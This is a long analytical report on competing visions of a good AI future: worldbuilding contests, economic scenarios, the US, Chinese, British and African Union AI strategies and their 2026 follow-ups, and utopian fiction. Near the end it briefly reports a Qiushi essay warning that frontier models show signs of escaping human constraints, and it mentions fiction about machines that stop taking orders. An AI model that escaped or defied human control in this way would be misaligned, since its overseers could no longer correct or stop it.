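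The Cambridge team says near-worldwide adoption of the system led to unprecedented international cooperation. That explains how cooperation continues, but rival governments would first have to agree to let the same AI into their administrations. The summary attributes safety mainly to a vast increase in research funding from the late 2020s. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as a world that moves "beyond" nation states, which fits oddly with a contest that required three balanced powers.

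Five more entries won third prizes. In one, by Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke of the University of Bristol, the most advanced systems are expensive and heavily regulated, and people consult them like oracles. Countries still want to fight, and do so in a virtual arena. A Kenyan team imagined online "digital nations" and artificial people who might be naturally averse to improving themselves, which would prevent runaway growth in their abilities.

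| World | Who holds the strongest AI | What keeps it safe | What keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light" | A global alliance, then humanity | Tests that reveal an AI's real expectations | Shared fear after an alarming test |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | A central project set up by treaty | Joint research, and suppression of other AI | An accord signed after a near-war |
| "Core Central" | One system that administers most of the world | Research funding and a UN agency | Coordination by the system itself |
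| The Bristol world | The operators of a few costly systems | Heavy regulation | Virtual contests between countries |

All three top entries put the strongest AI under a single central body, although FLI had asked for a world of balanced powers. Two, "To Light" and "Peace Through Prophecy", name an event that starts governments cooperating. Only "Peace Through Prophecy" describes a mechanism for keeping the powers in balance. All three need cooperative governments, and none relies on a benevolent company.

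Other entries relied on similar projects. In *Timeline to 2045*, the futurist David Wood, posting as dw2 (2022), credited safe AGI to a worldwide project built around the "Singularity Principles", a set of rules from his own book. He called the project one of the most challenging in human history.

### What the rules did to the stories

Several readers who commented on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, thought it implausible that AGI could exist for five years without overturning the balance of power. One organiser replied that they wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". They had changed one thing and kept much of the rest of the world familiar, and they hoped to try more radical assumptions later.

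The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a more general criticism. He asked readers to imagine a contest in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the coming pandemic. Entrants would have written about a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, masks that worked better and a public that obeyed every lockdown. A government that planned from those stories would have chosen bad policies, because it couldn't control how infectious or deadly the virus was. Kokotajlo expected entrants writing about AI to make similar assumptions, for example that it would advance slowly or be easy to make safe.

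A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose governments cooperate on AI in 20 of 100 possible futures, and 12 of those 20 turn out well, compared with 8 of the other 80. A contest that accepts only good futures would then find cooperation in 12 of 20 entries, or 60%, although it happens in only 20% of all futures. Judges could reasonably conclude that cooperation helps, but they couldn't infer from the entries how likely it is.

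FLI's conditions ruled out particular kinds of conflict. A team could write about a near-war, as Wagner's did, but the conflict could not become a major war. The balance-of-power condition also excluded futures that some people consider good. Amodei's 2024 plan, in which democracies gain military superiority and their adversaries eventually give up, would have broken the rules if it had succeeded by 2045. An entrant who thought one side would win the competition for AI therefore had to abandon that view or find a loophole.

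Kokotajlo proposed a world in which an AGI held all the real power but let the American, European and Chinese governments make many decisions, because people still wanted those governments to matter. This would satisfy FLI's wording, since the three governments could look evenly balanced even though a single system controlled everything.

Wagner defended the contest in the same discussion but worried about the stories it might reward. He suggested that the most likely good outcome might involve a small secret group inside an AI company, while FLI might prefer to publish a story in which governments came together to manage AI. Entrants would then write about governments even if they thought the secret group was more likely. He had no evidence that FLI would reject stories about such a group, and FLI repeatedly says that it does not endorse the winning ideas.

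Kokotajlo proposed telling entrants to keep the background realistic and then describe what people did to improve it. He objected to worlds that relied on luck, but not to plans that were very hard to carry out. The organiser agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from "agency rather than luck" and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules.

After becoming a finalist, Wagner admitted that he had played on "easy mode" himself. He had made the spread of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and so pool what they know, look effortless. He hoped the story would inspire people to do the hard work. Michael Vassar made a stronger admission about "Hall of Mirrors", his third-prize entry. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* says the story keeps AGI away from practical use while simpler AI remakes society. In an interview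 with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar calls it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and still be handled carefully enough for humanity to have a real chance of survival.

Some entrants were pessimistic despite the rules. Wagner was surprised by how many stories featured sinister corporations and a climate crisis. He thought few of the stories reflected how hard it would be to make AGI share human goals. A team could be pessimistic about business and still treat the control of AI as solved, because FLI had already specified that humanity survived.

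### Six good economies

"Positive AI Economic Futures" (2021) starts from a different premise, that AI can do most of today's jobs. The World Economic Forum, which is funded largely by big companies, produced it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the consultancy Roland Berger. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews with more than 150 people. Contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daniel Susskind (Catenacci, 2022, *Positive AI Economic Futures*). Science-fiction authors also took part to help policymakers imagine daily life in such an economy, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

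The organisers worried that AI could worsen inequality and deprive people of the purpose they find in work. They asked for good futures in order to start a discussion about which future people want and how to overcome the obstacles to it. The report therefore pairs its six futures with policies.

| Future | What makes it good | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | The whole world shares a much larger economy | Taxpayers, under a global tax regime |
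| Realigned companies | Large companies build AI that benefits humanity and hold less power | Shareholders, through new ownership rules and antitrust law |
| Flexible labour markets | People retrain and move into new occupations | Mostly the state, through education and safety nets |
| Human-centric AI | Society chooses AI that needs workers over AI that replaces them | Employers, who give up some automation or pay tax on it |
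| Fulfilling jobs | Machines take the dull and dangerous tasks | Employers, under pressure from unions and worker directors |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People need to work less and find meaning in unpaid activities | The state, through a universal basic income |

The participants did not agree on one picture of a good economy, and some of the six are hard to combine. Under human-centric AI, society limits automation so that people keep their jobs, while under civic empowerment it lets automation replace those jobs and pays everyone an income. A welder who is proud of her trade might prefer the first, and a cleaner with a bad back might prefer the second. This disagreement is about what work is for, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle it.

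In most of the futures, taxes, competition law and unions would put pressure on companies that preferred to keep their gains, so redistribution would not have to be voluntary. But shared prosperity does depend on governments cooperating. A country that stayed out of a global tax regime could attract AI companies by taxing them less, and participating countries would then have to lower their own rates or find a way to punish it.

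"Realigned companies" is the only one of the six futures mainly about the power of AI developers. Changing who owns a company doesn't necessarily change who runs its systems, as Altman's 2021 plan for citizen shareholders showed. Competition law could prevent one firm from dominating the market, but three remaining firms would still together decide what nearly everyone's AI could do. The other futures are mostly about jobs and income, so their omission of who controls AI is weaker evidence of a hidden assumption than it would be in a plan for governing AI.

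The World Economic Forum returned to the subject in January 2026. For *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, it asked chief strategy officers and other experts how AI and the supply of skills might develop by 2030. Companies could use the scenarios to "stress-test assumptions", so not all of them had to be good. Survey figures in the Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) give little reason to expect companies to share their gains unprompted. Nearly 45% of respondents thought AI would probably raise profit margins, while far fewer expected it to raise wages.

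### Two routes to 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, released "AI Pathways" in 2025 through its Existential Hope programme. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios after interviewing experts, and revised them through several rounds of comments. The institute chose futures that people often mention but rarely describe in practical detail, and asked "what would it actually take to get there?" Each scenario includes a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible, and the trade-offs.

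In the tool AI scenario, people build powerful systems that remain under human control, much as Tegmark proposed in 2024. Erkers described it to the Future of Life Institute as an alternative to the AGI race, one that puts human oversight and democratic control first. The second scenario follows d/acc, Buterin's programme of decentralised and defensive technology. Neither scenario depends on a benevolent company holding the most powerful system, since the first avoids building such a system and the second spreads capability among many people.

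Tool AI requires frontier developers to give up something valuable. A company that sells a system for designing drugs could not turn it into a general agent that runs the whole laboratory, even if customers wanted one. A voluntary promise would probably last only until a competitor broke it, so governments would need to limit how general or independent AI systems may be and inspect developers to enforce the limit. They would also need some assurance that rival countries were doing the same. The scenario therefore depends on trusting regulators, and probably foreign governments, rather than companies.

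d/acc can succeed only if somebody solves the funding problem that Buterin described. Governments could pay for defensive technology such as open vaccine designs, and companies could publish tools they would normally keep private. A government that wanted decentralisation would also have to resist taking over the tools in a crisis. d/acc needs less agreement between countries than tool AI does, because a town with good air filters is safer whatever its neighbours do.

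Erkers also discusses combining the two. They fit together quite well in medicine and computer security, where a specialised tool can be both controllable and widely available. They conflict over enforcement, since an authority strong enough to stop everyone from building general agents would have the kind of central power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

Buterin, who came up with d/acc, was among the experts consulted on it, and other contributors came from organisations that already favoured something similar. He can explain the idea better than anyone, but he may not be the best person to find its weakest point. The Foresight Institute tried to attract outside criticism. It calls the scenarios starting points for "stress-testing, not predictions or endorsements", and it worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site, to publish questions about their main milestones, with a $5,000 prize pool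 for comments. Readers can therefore check whether the world is moving towards either scenario, which was much harder with FLI's stories.

The Foresight Institute has also run its own worldbuilding contest about 2045. In "Cities of Orare", the winning world in *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and beyond, improving policy and the distribution of wealth. The organisers present such worlds as a way to ask what people can do now to bring them about.

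### Exercises that allow bad endings

Several other groups have left the outcome open. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a European research institute, presents five scenarios. The team consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which researchers list the main uncertainties and the possible values of each, then look for combinations that make sense together. International cooperation can be one of the uncertainties, with conflict as one of its values, so researchers don't have to assume cooperation or conflict from the start.

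The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) took a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology department to give civil servants a shared set of scenarios for testing policies. A department can use them to check whether its plan would still work if AI advanced faster than expected or if other countries stopped cooperating. But these tests don't show which future the public would prefer, the gap that FLI and the World Economic Forum wanted to fill.

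FLI has used both contests and workshops. Before Foresight's project, it and Metaculus ran a workshop, also called AI Pathways, that brought together professional forecasters and subject experts to estimate which policies would most reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human goals. The participants attached probabilities to their scenarios, so they had to consider how likely each condition was, which entrants in the 2022 contest did not have to do.

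Avin thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays may be the most promising ways to explore the future of AI, if they are realistic and use data. His interest in them led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play in which participants act as governments and companies competing to develop AI. The organiser of such a game doesn't need to decide beforehand whether the players will cooperate. A player who proposes a treaty has to persuade someone who may gain by refusing it, and if the talks fail, the players face the consequences for the rest of the game.

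## National AI strategies

Governments publish their own accounts of a good future with AI, and they can spend public money and pass laws to bring it about. The African Union (AU), which includes every African state, adopted its strategy in July 2024. Britain published its plan in January 2025. The White House released an action plan in July 2025, and China issued a domestic strategy and an international one the same summer.

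The United States and China have frontier developers on their own territory. The United Kingdom hosts laboratories, most of which belong to American companies, and African countries depend on suppliers outside the continent.

| Strategy | Who would hold the most capable AI | Expected of companies | Expected of other states | How citizens gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies | Build quickly and cooperate with federal testers | Buy American AI and adopt American export controls | Jobs, retraining, new medicines |
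| China | Chinese developers, under Communist Party leadership | Spread AI through the economy and share open-source models | Remove barriers to technology and work through the United Nations | Jobs, training, public services |
| United Kingdom | Foreign companies now, with British ones joining them by about 2030 | Give Britain a stake and influence in return for public help | Guarantee access to computing power | Growth, better health care and schools |
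| African Union | Companies outside Africa | Invest, and help to build African skills and data | Provide money and expertise, and a fair say in global rules | Farming, health, education, jobs |

### One story, several futures

*Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, treats national AI strategies as a hybrid of policy and discourse. Governments use them to allocate money and set rules, but also to persuade people that a particular future is coming. Bareis and Katzenbach used the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries to analyse policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany.

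Bareis and Katzenbach found almost the same story in all four countries. Each government presents AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, recalls a grand national past and warns of foreign competition. It then announces that national leaders will step in and guide the country to its opportunities. The futures the governments described differed much more, in line with each country's politics, economy and culture. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once a government commits large sums to its chosen future, other paths become harder to take.

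Their sample predates the strategies in the table and includes no African country, but much of the story still fits these newer strategies. The White House recalls the space race. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary who commissioned his country's plan, cites Alan Turing and Tim Berners-Lee, then warns that the UK risks falling behind. China's domestic strategy fits less well, since it promises "revolutionary leaps" in production but names no rival.

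The story that AI is coming whatever anyone does also affects how governments discuss control. For officials who accept it, the main question left is which country will lead, and they have little reason to ask whether any company or state should hold such powerful systems.

### American dominance through private companies

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of President Trump's advisers promise an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, "all at once". They expect Americans to discover new materials and drugs, and to read ancient scrolls that scholars had given up on. They say the country must first win a race for "global dominance", because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

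America's AI Action Plan says that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but it relies on private companies to build them. The government's main task is to remove obstacles for those companies. Agencies would look for regulations to repeal, review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under the previous administration, and consider a state's AI rules before giving it AI funding. Developers would decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights.

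In return, the government would buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", which gives officials some influence over the models' output. Companies would run their own computing infrastructure in peacetime, but the Defense Department would sign agreements giving it priority access in a national emergency such as a major war.

The White House warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models "in partnership with" their developers. This assumes that developers are benevolent, and the White House gives no reason to expect all of them to agree to testing.

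The advisers are stricter about synthetic DNA. They would require federally funded laboratories to buy it only from suppliers that screen their customers, and they want enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". They evidently know that voluntary promises can fail, but they don't explain why such promises are enough from the developer of a model that could help design a pathogen.

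The White House promises that AI will improve workers' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Data centres will need electricians and specialists in heating and cooling. Employers could reimburse AI training tax-free, and the Labor Department would study AI's effects on jobs and pay for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI. This retraining would be unnecessary if AI only complemented work.

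The plan promises that workers will gain, but it contains neither a dividend nor a tax on AI profits. If employers replace workers whenever a machine is cheaper, some of those workers will retrain and find other jobs, and everyone may benefit from new medicines. The plan provides no income for those who can't find another job. Its promise therefore depends on what employers choose to do, or on new jobs appearing fast enough.

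The White House offers American chips, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, describes this as a clear change from the Biden administration, whose proposed worldwide rules on chip access had provoked a backlash from allies. The alliance resembles Amodei's 2024 entente, but the White House mainly wants members to build on American technology and copy American export controls rather than promote democracy.

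Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Washington would consider penalizing allies that supply goods the United States has withheld from an adversary. It could use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. This pressure gives allies a reason to comply while they need the American market, but also a reason to reduce their dependence on it. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* suggests that selling complete packages, from computing power to applications, may make American AI harder to sell abroad.

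The White House says little about the other half of the cooperative-government assumption, that the government will use AI lawfully at home. It says that government policy must not interfere with free speech in AI systems. It also wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and permanently automate as many priority tasks as possible. It mentions surveillance when criticising Chinese companies for shaping international standards, but proposes no limits on American agencies like the red lines Amodei later drew.

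### China's targets for use

The Chinese government sets targets for how widely people use AI, while the White House's goal is about who has the best AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The policy, usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and global cooperation.

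The State Council doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, households or firms, and its target measures access rather than control. Its list of smart devices includes phones, cars, robots and wearables, so China could get a long way towards 90% through ordinary product upgrades.

AI Plus has the Communist Party lead the initiative throughout and names no company as the future holder of the strongest systems. Officials would invest state capital in AI, buy it for public services, assess its security and keep a register of it. Companies would work under "government guidance and industry self-discipline". They would still design and sell the models, but the Party would have final control, and the State Council mentions no court, election or independent body that could overrule it.

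China's State Council promises that all people will share in the benefits of AI. Most of these benefits would be services, such as a high-quality health assistant for everyone, teaching suited to each pupil, and help with caring for children and the elderly. To protect employment, officials would steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs, support retraining, and encourage the use of AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. Although China and the United States disagree on much of AI policy, both rely on jobs and training to spread the gains, and neither plans to pay citizens a share of the profits.

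The same document calls for AI in public security "early warning" and for more precise identification of information online. If officials used these systems against people they dislike, as the removal test assumes, the health assistant could still work well for most of the population. But the state could also use what it knows about critics to shut them out of jobs or services, and not everyone would share in the benefits. The promise therefore depends on the government treating its citizens fairly. Nothing in AI Plus supports that assumption, so the grade is "needed but unsaid".

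China's offer to other countries came three days after the American plan. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity", whose potential people can fully unleash only through "global solidarity". The 13 points include these proposals:

- make the United Nations the main channel for global rules, and support its new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI
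- have the leading AI countries help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data
- recognise one another's safety assessments, and share information about risks and emergencies
- build open-source communities across borders, and "reduce and remove technology barriers"

The action plan sets no budget for any of these and no deadlines of its own. It calls for every country to respect the others' sovereignty, so a government could sign up to all 13 points and remain free to use AI on its own citizens as it liked.

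This cooperation would suit China well, since the technology barriers that matter most to it are American export controls on chips. China's self-interest makes the offer more believable, because a government that wants foreign partners for its models and fewer restrictions on its imports has a good reason to keep sharing. It would have less reason if the restrictions ended or its companies no longer needed the partners.

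### Britain's search for a stake

Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), wants Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He argues that if progress continues, the people and countries who decide how AI systems operate will have enormous influence over everyone's lives. If Britain had no stake in those systems, the decisions would be "made entirely outside our borders". Clifford discusses who controls AI more openly than the American or Chinese planners do, perhaps because Britain can't assume that it will have control.

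The plan's largest figure is £400 billion, the amount that AI adoption could add to the British economy by 2030. Clifford takes it from a consultancy's study of Google's impact in the UK, which is not a neutral source. The figure is an estimate of what businesses could gain by using AI, and most of that gain wouldn't require Britain to own any AI.

Clifford addresses ownership by proposing a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would maximise the country's "stake in frontier AI". He says this can't be left to the "invisible hand" and points to the state agencies that directed industrial growth in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. The unit would offer companies investment, data centre sites, valuable public data, help recruiting foreign talent, and cooperation with the security services. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and influence over how companies govern frontier AI.

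This bargain requires developers to want what Britain has, but not to be generous. A start-up short of money and computing power might accept a government director on its board, but a company worth hundreds of billions can find data centre sites in many countries. Clifford doesn't say what form British influence would take, and shares alone wouldn't guarantee any.

The sums available are also modest. According to a progress report published a year after the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in and support British companies. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $650 million, or less than 0.1% of OpenAI's value in March 2026. The money could matter a great deal to a young firm that might later reach the frontier, but it couldn't buy meaningful influence over any company already there.

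Britain's most obvious claim to being at the frontier of AI is Google DeepMind, which Clifford counts among the "local winners". It has its headquarters in London and employs many of the country's best researchers, but Google owns it. If Google and the British government disagreed about a model, British law would give ministers some power over its use in the UK, though they couldn't tell Google what to build.

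Clifford's target for public computing power has a similar problem. He wants the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for researchers and start-ups, to grow at least 20-fold by 2030. The government accepted this target in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. A footnote in the plan assumes that computing needs will grow fourfold every year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. Relative to those needs, a resource 20 times larger would be about a fiftieth of its present size. The expansion is affordable because Clifford expects each pound to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so spending would have to rise only about two and a half times. He intended public machines to supply only a small part of the computing Britain uses.

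Most of the rest would come from private data centres in the UK and from "like-minded" countries. Clifford wants agreements that guarantee access to allies' computing power, and he assumes without argument that the allies would honour them in a shortage. He does plan for some trouble, since one purpose of the public machines is to keep critical services running when markets fail.

In a statement to the UK Parliament, the responsible minister compared the new team to the Vaccines Task Force, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The comparison supports the case for acting quickly. But Britain could keep the doses it bought, whereas a developer that sells access to a model can later change or withdraw it.

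The UK government's case for AI is stronger in public services. A £21 million fund already helps over half of England's acute hospital trusts use AI to read chest scans and find lung cancer sooner. In pilots, AI is helping some teachers with lesson plans and marking, which can take them more than 15 hours a week. Because the health service is tax-funded and free to use, patients benefit from faster diagnosis without paying for it. This doesn't depend on companies voluntarily sharing their profits, but the health service must be able to afford what they charge.

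### An African strategy built around outside suppliers

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra. They want a prosperous, integrated Africa in which "African-centric" AI supports growth and makes the continent a key player. The strategy has 15 areas of action, and its priorities include farming, health, education and climate adaptation.

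The AU strategy gives inconsistent figures for AI's economic benefits. It cites an estimate that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that a 5% share would bring Africa $110 billion to $220 billion. It also cites a forecast that AI could contribute up to $1.5 trillion, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But the AU puts Africa's combined output at about $3.4 trillion, and 6% of that is roughly $204 billion, close to the top of the range it calculated from the 5% share. The strategy cites no source that explains why Africa should capture 5% of the gains.

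The AU openly acknowledges that African countries hold little of the technology. Africa has at least 15% of the world's people but only 1.8% of its large data centres, about 97 of 5,364. African facilities meet only about a tenth of the continent's demand for data storage. Most of the data on Africans is held by "a handful of companies", and the AU warns that AI from elsewhere could undermine national sovereignty.

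The AU strategy's main proposal is that African governments and businesses should pay for most of the continent's AI development, "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", but it describes current investment by African companies as insignificant. To fill the gap, the AU turns to development agencies, friendly governments and foreign technology companies. It notes that these companies "often leverage data generated by African users".

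That remark is a good moral argument for foreign companies to share their gains, but the strategy gives much less reason to believe that they will. The AU asks them for financial and technical "assistance", which is voluntary. If the companies decline, African countries would have to find the money themselves or do without some of the projects.

African governments have some bargaining power if they negotiate together. The continent has more than 1.4 billion people, and its free-trade area is supposed to become a single market. The African Union's strategy proposes common rules for data, shared data sets, harmonised taxes and joint positions before international meetings. A company might resist privacy rules in one small country, but it would be less willing to do so if it risked losing customers across the continent. But each member state has to put the strategy into national law, and any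 of them could attract a data centre by offering weaker rules than its neighbours.

The African Union pays more attention than the other planners to how governments might use AI against their own people. It lists unlawful surveillance of citizens among the dangers of AI and cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over the technology. It proposes new laws and the enforcement of existing ones, so its protections still depend on governments being willing to limit their own power.

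Time may be the larger difficulty. Under the plan, 2025 and 2026 are for developing national strategies, setting up institutions and raising funds. Work on the core projects begins in 2028, after a review in 2027 and four years after the plan's adoption. Until then, African hospitals and schools that want advanced AI will mostly have to accept foreign suppliers' terms.

### Two governments planning for the same lead

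The American and Chinese governments could each deliver much of what they promise from AI without beating the other. Americans would not miss out on new drugs, for example, if nine in ten Chinese users had an AI agent by 2030. The White House's online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* attributes growth, jobs and discoveries to the uses of technology, and the full plan identifies slow adoption, especially in established organisations, as the bottleneck. By that reasoning, a country in second place could still get most of the promised benefits.

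One country can gain a lead over others only at their expense. The American plan opens with a statement from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* traces China's ambitions to a 2017 plan to become a global AI leader by 2030. Since there can be more than one leader, China could achieve that goal while the United States remained strong. The American plan, however, requires China's to fail at least in part, because a China with comparable AI would challenge American dominance.

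The two governments' strategies also work against each other. Washington wants to verify the location of advanced chips and extend export controls to the components of chip-making machines. Beijing wants breakthroughs in its own chips and in very large computing clusters. American restrictions give Chinese planners more reason to replace American suppliers, and Chinese successes then give Washington more reason to tighten the restrictions. The critics of Amodei's entente described the same pattern in military terms, as a security dilemma.

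Both governments also hope to supply AI to the rest of the world. Washington wants its technology to be the global "gold standard", and Beijing offers open-source models and training to developing countries. Users don't always have to choose between them. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips. Governments may find it harder to avoid choosing if joining an American alliance means adopting American export controls.

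This rivalry is partly an opportunity for African governments, since they can ask for better terms when two suppliers want their business. It could also split the AU. If some members joined the American alliance while others built their public services around Chinese systems, they would find it harder to agree on the common data rules and joint positions that give the continent its bargaining power.

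Britain has less room to bargain with the United States and China for better terms from each. Clifford's "like-minded partners" are unlikely to include China, so his plan works best if the United States leads and remains willing to share. But the greater the American lead, the less the United States would need what Britain could offer in return.

### What the governments did in 2026

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order implemented the partnership with developers described in the action plan.

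According to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government early access for up to 30 days, but doesn't have to.

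Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) says the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the signed text also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

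On paper, the order depends entirely on developers volunteering. A company that refused would break no rule, and the government would learn about a dangerous model when everyone else did. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. The government may well have obtained more cooperation as a result, but cooperation out of fear of punishment isn't the free partnership the White House had described.

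The order is less reassuring for other countries. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but hadn't released it by September. The tests are classified. A foreign government deciding whether to run its tax system on American AI therefore can't find out which models Washington might want to hold back, or who counts as a trusted partner. This gives allies, whom the White House asked in 2025 to build on American technology, a new reason to keep an alternative.

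The administration continued in the same direction in late September, when it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

China followed up its offer to other countries with a second action plan on 17 July 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists measures in eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the plan jointly with other departments and also coordinates AI Plus. Its officials therefore have to meet the 90% target at home while sharing responsibility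 for helping other countries catch up, and these duties will conflict if computing power runs short.

On 3 November the same agency said China would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng. This carries out a promise in AI Plus, which had called for new laws and better risk monitoring. It is weaker evidence of international cooperation, because China can regulate its own developers without other governments' help. China proposed in 2025 that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, which common standards would make easier. The United States would probably be the last to accept Chinese results, because under its own plan federal testers are to search Chinese models for hidden backdoors and Communist Party talking points.

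An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The White House had conceded in 2025 that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". If both governments took these statements seriously, they would have a selfish reason to cooperate, like the one that alarming test results provide in Yass's prize-winning story. The same fear could also lead them to compete, since a government that expects somebody to build such a system may decide to build it first.

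## Utopian fiction and philosophy

Unlike a ministry, which has to plan with the institutions it already has, a novelist can start with a finished society and let a character explain how people built it. Novelists often describe things that no government strategy covers, such as what happens to someone who refuses to work.

In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), the state controls the economy. In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a billion people buy shares in an automated society, while everyone outside it lives under the machines' owners. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, intelligent machines are in charge. All three authors describe comfortable lives and explain how the controller came to power and what holds it back.

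### The same machine as hope and fear

Stories about AI tend to treat control as the difference between a good future and a bad one. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts their hopes and fears into four pairs. Cave and Dihal argue that control links the hope and fear in each pair, so a hope can turn into its parallel fear when people lose control of the machine.

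| Hope | Parallel fear | How losing control could turn one into the other |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | A man copies his mind into a computer, and its operator edits the copy |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Machines do a woman's job, and their owner decides whether she eats |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: humans become redundant to each other | An AI companion keeps its user away from his friends |
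| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | An army's machines stop taking orders |

Cave and Dihal add that these ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even when the ideas have little to do with the real technology.

The fourth pair shows why a future that is good for everyone depends on which humans control the machines, as well as whether any do. Dominance is a hope only for those who gain the power. The people they dominate have lost control of their lives, even if the machines never rebel.

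### Bellamy's single employer

Bellamy wrote long before computers, and his planners direct human workers. But he shared a worry that people now have about AI, that a few organisations could take over most of the economy. His narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000. West's host, Dr. Leete, explains that monopolies kept absorbing smaller firms until, early in the twentieth century, the American people merged them into one national business, "The Great Trust". The nation became the only employer, and every citizen now shares in its profits.

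Leete says the change involved "absolutely no violence". Decades of watching big companies had taught the public that large organisations are efficient, so people stopped hating the companies and decided to run them for themselves. By then the whole population supported the merger, and nobody could have resisted it by force. This explains why the owners would have lost a fight, but not why they didn't prevent the change earlier. Leete says most of the new wealth had gone to the rich, who could have used it to buy newspapers and legislators long before public opinion turned. Amodei fears the holders of AI fortunes will do the same.

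In Bellamy's Boston, the nation owns everything and gives every worker an equal living, so redistribution isn't voluntary. The nation attracts volunteers to unpleasant or difficult jobs with shorter hours instead of higher pay.

The President of the United States runs this economy as general-in-chief of an "industrial army", and several rules restrain him:

- He must have risen through every grade from common labourer, and must have spent some years out of office before he stands.
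- He serves for five years, after which Congress approves or condemns his report.
- An inspectorate looks for faulty goods and misconduct by officials.
- His administration can't stop making any product that people are still willing to pay for, and a large enough petition compels it to make a new one.

The last rule gives consumers real control over what the economy produces. The other rules are weaker than they look. Congress reviews the president's record only after his term ends, and the inspectorate, which Leete calls the president's "right hand", is poorly placed to investigate him.

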